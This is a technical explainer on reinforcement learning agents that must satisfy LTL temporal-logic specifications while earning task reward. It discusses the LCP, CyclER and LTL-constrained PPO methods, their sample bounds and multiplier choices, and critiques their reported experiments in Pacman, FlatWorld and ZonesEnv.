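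LCP next searches for a low-cost policy inside each accepting component. The lowest-cost behaviour may avoid the accepting state, so LCP takes a random permitted action with a small probability η. In an example from Voloshin and colleagues, one loop has two steps, each with a cost of 4. A second loop passes through the accepting state and has three steps, with costs of 4, 7 and 7. Choosing between the loops at random gives an average cost of 5.2 per step. (The paper gives 5 because it doesn't weight the loops by their length.) Taking the second loop once in a hundred times lowers the average to 4.03 and still satisfies the formula with probability 1.

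Finally, LCP plans a route from the start to the accepting components by solving a shortest-path problem in which arriving at a component costs b times that component's average cost. A run that never arrives costs K/ε_P, where K exceeds any cost a successful policy could incur and ε_P is the tolerance for the satisfaction probability. With K = 100 and ε_P = 0.01, a failed run costs 10,000. Lowering the satisfaction probability by more than 0.01 then adds more than 100 to the expected cost, which is more than the agent could save.

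So LCP also uses a weighted sum internally, but it avoids the problem of the unknown p_min by tolerating a small loss of probability.

The basic version stops planning at the first accepting component it reaches, even if a lower-cost one lies beyond it. Suppose the first component costs 1 to reach and 5 per step, and the second costs 4 to reach by way of the first and 1 per step. With b = 10, stopping at the first costs 1 + 10 × 5 = 51, while continuing to the second costs 4 + 10 × 1 = 14. Voloshin and colleagues address this in an appendix with a version that tries every nonempty set of target components, or 1,023 sets for ten components. This version needs few extra samples, but its computation can grow exponentially with the number of components.

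### What the sample bound says

Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples LCP needs for each pair of a state and an action is

1/β + (1/ε_C²) · [ |S|²K⁴ / (c_min² ε_P⁴) + b² Σ |A_i|² c_max² / (1 − Δ_i)² ].

Here ε_C is the tolerance for cost, |S| is the number of states in the product, and c_min and c_max are the smallest and largest costs per step. The sum runs over the accepting components, and |A_i| is the size of component i. Δ_i is between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 if the agent's position in the component depends for a long time on where it entered.

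The first term is for finding the possible transitions, the second for planning the route, and the third for estimating the average costs. Halving the probability tolerance multiplies the second term by 16, and halving the cost tolerance multiplies the second and third terms by 4. The designer doesn't need to know Δ_i, because the algorithm keeps halving its estimation error until a test on the estimated model succeeds.

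The bound is polynomial but still very large. With 100 states, K = 100, a minimum cost of 1, and tolerances of 0.1 for probability and 1 for cost, its second term alone is 10¹⁶.

In practice, LCP needed far fewer samples than the theory suggests. Voloshin and colleagues tested it on a version of Pacman with 5 rows and 8 columns, where the agent must eventually collect food and always avoid a ghost. The ghost takes the shortest path towards the agent with probability 0.4 and otherwise moves at random. According to the paper, the theory suggests about 350 samples per state-action pair just to find the accepting components, but LCP found a good policy after 11 per pair, or about 66,000 in total.

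They also divided Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, into 32 × 32 combinations of position and speed. LCP's success rate approached 1 in both environments. The comparison method, a form of Q-learning that receives a signal only for satisfying the formula, learned much more slowly in Pacman and failed in Mountain Car. Extra hints about progress helped it in both environments but worsened its results in the packet example with two hackers, where the best satisfaction probability was 0.5.

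These experiments barely test the conflict between a specification and a task reward, because every step cost 1. The average cost is then the same for every policy, and the total cost before settling measures only time, so the agent had no incentive to violate the formula. Voloshin and colleagues also judged success in Pacman after 100 steps, although the formula requires the agent to avoid the ghost forever.

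Another test shows the weakness of "infinitely often", which sets no deadline for the next visit. A robot on a grid of 2 rows and 5 columns must keep walking between an office and a coffee room in the two upper corners. Because every step had the same cost, LCP learned to stay put and occasionally take a random action. If the robot takes one of its five actions at random with probability 0.01 per step, a round trip takes nearly 12,000 steps on average instead of 8. When Voloshin and colleagues added a limit of five steps each way to the formula, the robot completed every round trip in 10 steps.

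### Three ways to state the requirement

LCP measures its tolerance from the best achievable probability. A designer might prefer to demand a fixed probability, but then the result depends on what the environment allows. Suppose a robot has to carry a sample across an icy yard and has three options:

| Option | Probability of success | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cross carefully | 0.75 | 2 |
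| Cross quickly | 0.70 | 5 |
| Stay inside | 0 | 6 |

If the designer puts the probability of success first, the robot crosses carefully. If the designer instead requires a probability of at least 0.9, the problem has no solution. With a minimum of 0.7, the robot crosses quickly, which lowers its success probability by 0.05 and raises its reward by 3 units.

If more ice lowers the best achievable probability to 0.65, no policy can meet a fixed requirement of 0.7, but some policy can still come within 0.05 of the best.

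### A multiplier that adjusts itself

A common way to enforce a fixed threshold is a Lagrange multiplier. Like a fixed weight, it multiplies the specification's term in a sum with the reward. The difference is that the learner raises the multiplier while the policy misses the threshold and lowers it while the policy exceeds it. With threshold t, multiplier μ and step size α, the update is

μ ← max(0, μ + α·(t − P)).

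In the icy yard, the robot prefers staying inside if μ is below about 1.4, crossing quickly if it is between 1.4 and 60, and crossing carefully if it is above 60. Suppose t = 0.7, α = 10, and μ starts at 0. The robot first stays inside, so μ rises to 7. It then crosses quickly and meets the threshold exactly, so μ stays at 7, a suitable weight that the designer didn't have to work out.

With t = 0.72, no single option meets the threshold exactly. After the first update, μ rises by 0.2 at a time until it passes 60, which takes about 265 updates. The robot then switches to crossing carefully, μ falls below 60, and the robot switches back. In the long run, it crosses carefully 40 percent of the time, which gives an average success probability of 0.72. But if training stops at the wrong moment, the designer gets a policy that succeeds with probability 0.70. To meet the threshold reliably, the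 robot has to randomize between the two crossings.

With t = 0.9, no policy can meet the requirement, so μ keeps rising. Once μ passes 60, the robot crosses carefully and continues to do so, because no other policy is more likely to satisfy the specification. In this example, an impossible requirement therefore leads to the lexicographic choice. The method might work less well with a neural network, since an ever larger multiplier can make the reward negligible and destabilize training. If the learner caps μ below 60, the robot crosses quickly.

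### Neural networks and a fixed multiplier

Shah and colleagues start from a Lagrangian but then fix the multiplier. Their learner maximizes

R + μV,

where R is the discounted task reward and V is a substitute for the satisfaction probability. V gives a reward for every visit to an accepting state and discounts it by the number of earlier visits instead of the time. A long wait between visits therefore costs nothing, as with the ζ translation.

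They prove that a policy maximizing this sum solves the constrained problem, in which V comes first, if

μ > (R_max − R_min) / (ε(1 − γ)).

R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest task rewards per step, γ is the discount factor for the task reward, and ε is a gap in V between the best policies and all others. This is the earlier weight-threshold rule with V in place of the satisfaction probability.

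The gap exists if there are finitely many policies, but neural networks can represent infinitely many. The patrol robot could, for example, try the repair with probability y. As y shrinks, its value V approaches the best value, so no gap exists. The lack of a gap does no harm here because the extra reward shrinks in proportion to the lost probability, so any weight that rules out the repair altogether also rules out trying it occasionally.

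In other continuous problems, no finite weight eliminates violations. Suppose a robot that exceeds a safe speed by v gains a reward of v and violates the specification with probability v². If the weighted sum uses this probability directly, the robot maximizes v − μv² by choosing v = 1/(2μ), which is positive for every finite μ. With μ = 100, however, the violation probability is only 0.000025.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that designers often can't verify the gap, so they treat μ as a setting to tune. They set μ to 400 in their simplest environment. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.98, the theorem would cover this choice only for a gap above 0.125.

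### Rewarding progress through the automaton

A large multiplier doesn't help if the agent never reaches an accepting state. In FlatWorld, the simplest environment, an agent moves on a plane and must keep visiting a red, a green and a yellow region in turn without entering a blue one. It earns task reward in small purple regions. If only accepting states earn credit for following the specification, the agent gets none until it has visited all three regions, and by then it has usually learned to collect purple rewards.

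Cycle Experience Replay (CyclER) gives partial credit for progress through the automaton. Before training, it lists the paths that lead to an accepting state and the cycles that lead from one accepting state to the next. Each transition on a three-transition path gives a reward of 1/3. After an episode, CyclER compares the agent's behaviour with every path and assigns the rewards from the path on which the agent made the most progress. For example, if the three transitions require reaching red, green and yellow, an agent that reached red and green but not yellow gets 2/3.

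Once a transition has given a reward, it gives no more until the agent reaches an accepting state. Otherwise, an agent could collect rewards forever by circling a part of the automaton that overlaps with an accepting cycle, without ever completing that cycle, much like the boat in the lagoon. Shah and colleagues prove that a policy that maximizes the new reward still satisfies the formula with close to the highest possible probability. The proof assumes a limit on how long unsuccessful runs keep visiting accepting states, and the discount factor for visits must be close enough to 1.

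In the two harder environments, the agent also earns reward for getting closer to the next region. These distance measures come from quantitative semantics, which replace "true" or "false" with a number showing how clearly a run satisfies or violates a formula. CyclER scores one transition at a time because a single score for a whole run can be misleading. A conjunction's score is the lowest score among its parts, so a run that visits two of three regions can score worse than one that visits none and barely enters the forbidden region.

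Scores can also favour the wrong policy even when they identify violations correctly. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a large margin in most runs can outweigh occasional violations. Suppose one policy satisfies the specification with a margin of 10 in 80 percent of runs and narrowly violates it in the rest, scoring about 0 in those runs. Its average score is about 8. A second policy always satisfies the specification with a margin of 2, so its average is only 2. The paper proves that the satisfaction probability is at least the average score divided by the highest possible score. If that maximum is 10, the bound is about 0.8 for the first policy and only 0.2 for the second, even though the second never violates the specification.

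### More visits, less reward

Shah and colleagues tested CyclER in FlatWorld and two other environments. In ZonesEnv, a robot must keep visiting four coloured zones and loses reward in hazard areas. In ButtonsEnv, it must keep pressing two buttons without touching moving obstacles. The table shows the average number of visits to accepting states per run, followed by the task reward.

| Method | FlatWorld | ZonesEnv | ButtonsEnv |
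|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0; 45.3 | 1.8; −27.8 | 2.6; 30.4 |
| Reward at accepting states only | 0.0; 103.4 | 0.0; −3.8 | 0.0; 118.8 |
| The same, without task reward in training | 0.8; 30.8 | 0.0; −2.7 | 0.6; 13.2 |
| TLTL (score for the whole run) | – | 0.0; −4.0 | 0.0; 9.6 |
| BHNR (scores for parts of the run) | – | 0.0; −0.8 | 0.0; 35.8 |

CyclER was the only method that repeatedly completed the tasks, although its task reward was mediocre in two environments and the lowest in ZonesEnv. In FlatWorld and ButtonsEnv, the second method earned the most task reward by ignoring the specification, as happened with the weighted sums in the patrol example. Competition from the task reward explains only part of the second method's failure, since it rarely completed the tasks even without that competition, as the third row shows.

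To check that the task reward still influenced CyclER, Shah and colleagues trained it on the specification alone in FlatWorld. It made 2.2 visits and earned a reward of 27.4, compared with 2.0 visits and a reward of 45.3 when it trained on both. Training on both also changed its path, adding detours to purple regions. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the same multiplier of 400 earned only 34.3 in a separate test of different multipliers, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

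In that separate test, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly between multipliers of 200 and 300. At 100 and 200, it averaged no visits and earned rewards of 62.7 and 69.6. At 300, it averaged 2.0 visits and earned 37.2, and the results at 400 were similar. A designer who tried only the first two values might conclude that the method doesn't work.

### What finite runs leave unproved

All these figures come from finite runs. Training episodes lasted 120 to 750 steps, and Shah and colleagues used longer runs for the final evaluation so that the agent could complete its task more than once. They report average visits rather than an estimate of the satisfaction probability.

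Two visits don't show that the agent will repeat the task forever. If it had a 1 percent risk of entering the blue region in each round, its probability of satisfying the specification would be 0, like that of the patrol robot that keeps repairing the wire. The average also doesn't show how many runs ended in a violation, because an agent that completes two rounds and then enters the blue region gets the same count as one that completes two rounds and stays safe.

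A model checker could answer the question in a small finite model, as it did for the grid robots. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* calls guarantees for learning LTL objectives in continuous spaces an open problem. In such spaces, an agent may need infinitely many steps to reach its long-run behaviour, so finite runs can't establish what that behaviour will be.

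### Reporting violations and reward separately

*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses automata to monitor the rules and assign a cost to each violation, with higher costs for more serious rules. The learner maximizes the task reward while keeping the expected discounted cost within a budget, using a multiplier that adjusts during training.

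Such a budget differs from a threshold on the satisfaction probability. Ignoring discounting, a policy with one accident in 10 percent of runs has the same expected cost as a policy with ten accidents in 1 percent of runs, but the first satisfies the rule with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.99. The convergence theorem also doesn't guarantee that the budget holds, because its bound for the constraint contains a term of the order of the largest possible deviation from the budget, which doesn't shrink with longer training.

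In their version of ZonesEnv, a robot must follow rules such as "avoid blue until green". Zhang and colleagues report the reward alongside the rate of wall collisions:

| Method | Reward | Wall collisions |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without constraints | 17.95 | 3.7% |
| PPO with a shield | 15.92 | 12.0% |
| PPO with ordinary cost constraints | 23.23 | 6.0% |
| PPO with LTL constraints, setting A | 17.86 | 4.3% |
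| PPO with LTL constraints, setting B | 18.61 | 4.7% |

These results don't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that their method consistently reduces violations. The unconstrained learner hit the wall least often, and the differences between it and the two LTL versions are well within the reported variation over three training runs. The final multipliers were only 0.0048 and 0.0018, so the constraints probably had little influence. The table also gives no rate for violations of the colour rules, which are different from wall collisions.

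*One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) describes another way to handle constraints that the agent can't always meet. The agent maximizes its return while staying safe where that is still possible, and minimizes the worst violation where it isn't. This avoids the impossible demand in the icy yard, but the overall method is meant to maximize the probability of satisfying the specification, without a separate task reward.

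*SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for agents that follow LTL formulas, with 19 variants of navigation and robot-arm environments. It has no secondary reward, and its default reward is zero. It measures success, violations, and the number of steps and visits to accepting states.

*One Subgoal at a Time* reports violations separately from visits, unlike Shah and colleagues' results. In one group of endless tasks, the robot must keep visiting two coloured zones while avoiding two others. The paper's method violated the safety rule in 4 percent of runs, while two earlier methods did so in 34 and 46 percent. In runs without violations, the three methods averaged about 55, 45 and 30 visits, respectively. Judged only by visits, the two earlier methods would look slower but not less safe. Users can define their own rewards in these environments, so a researcher could add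 one that conflicts with the formulas and measure how many violations it causes.
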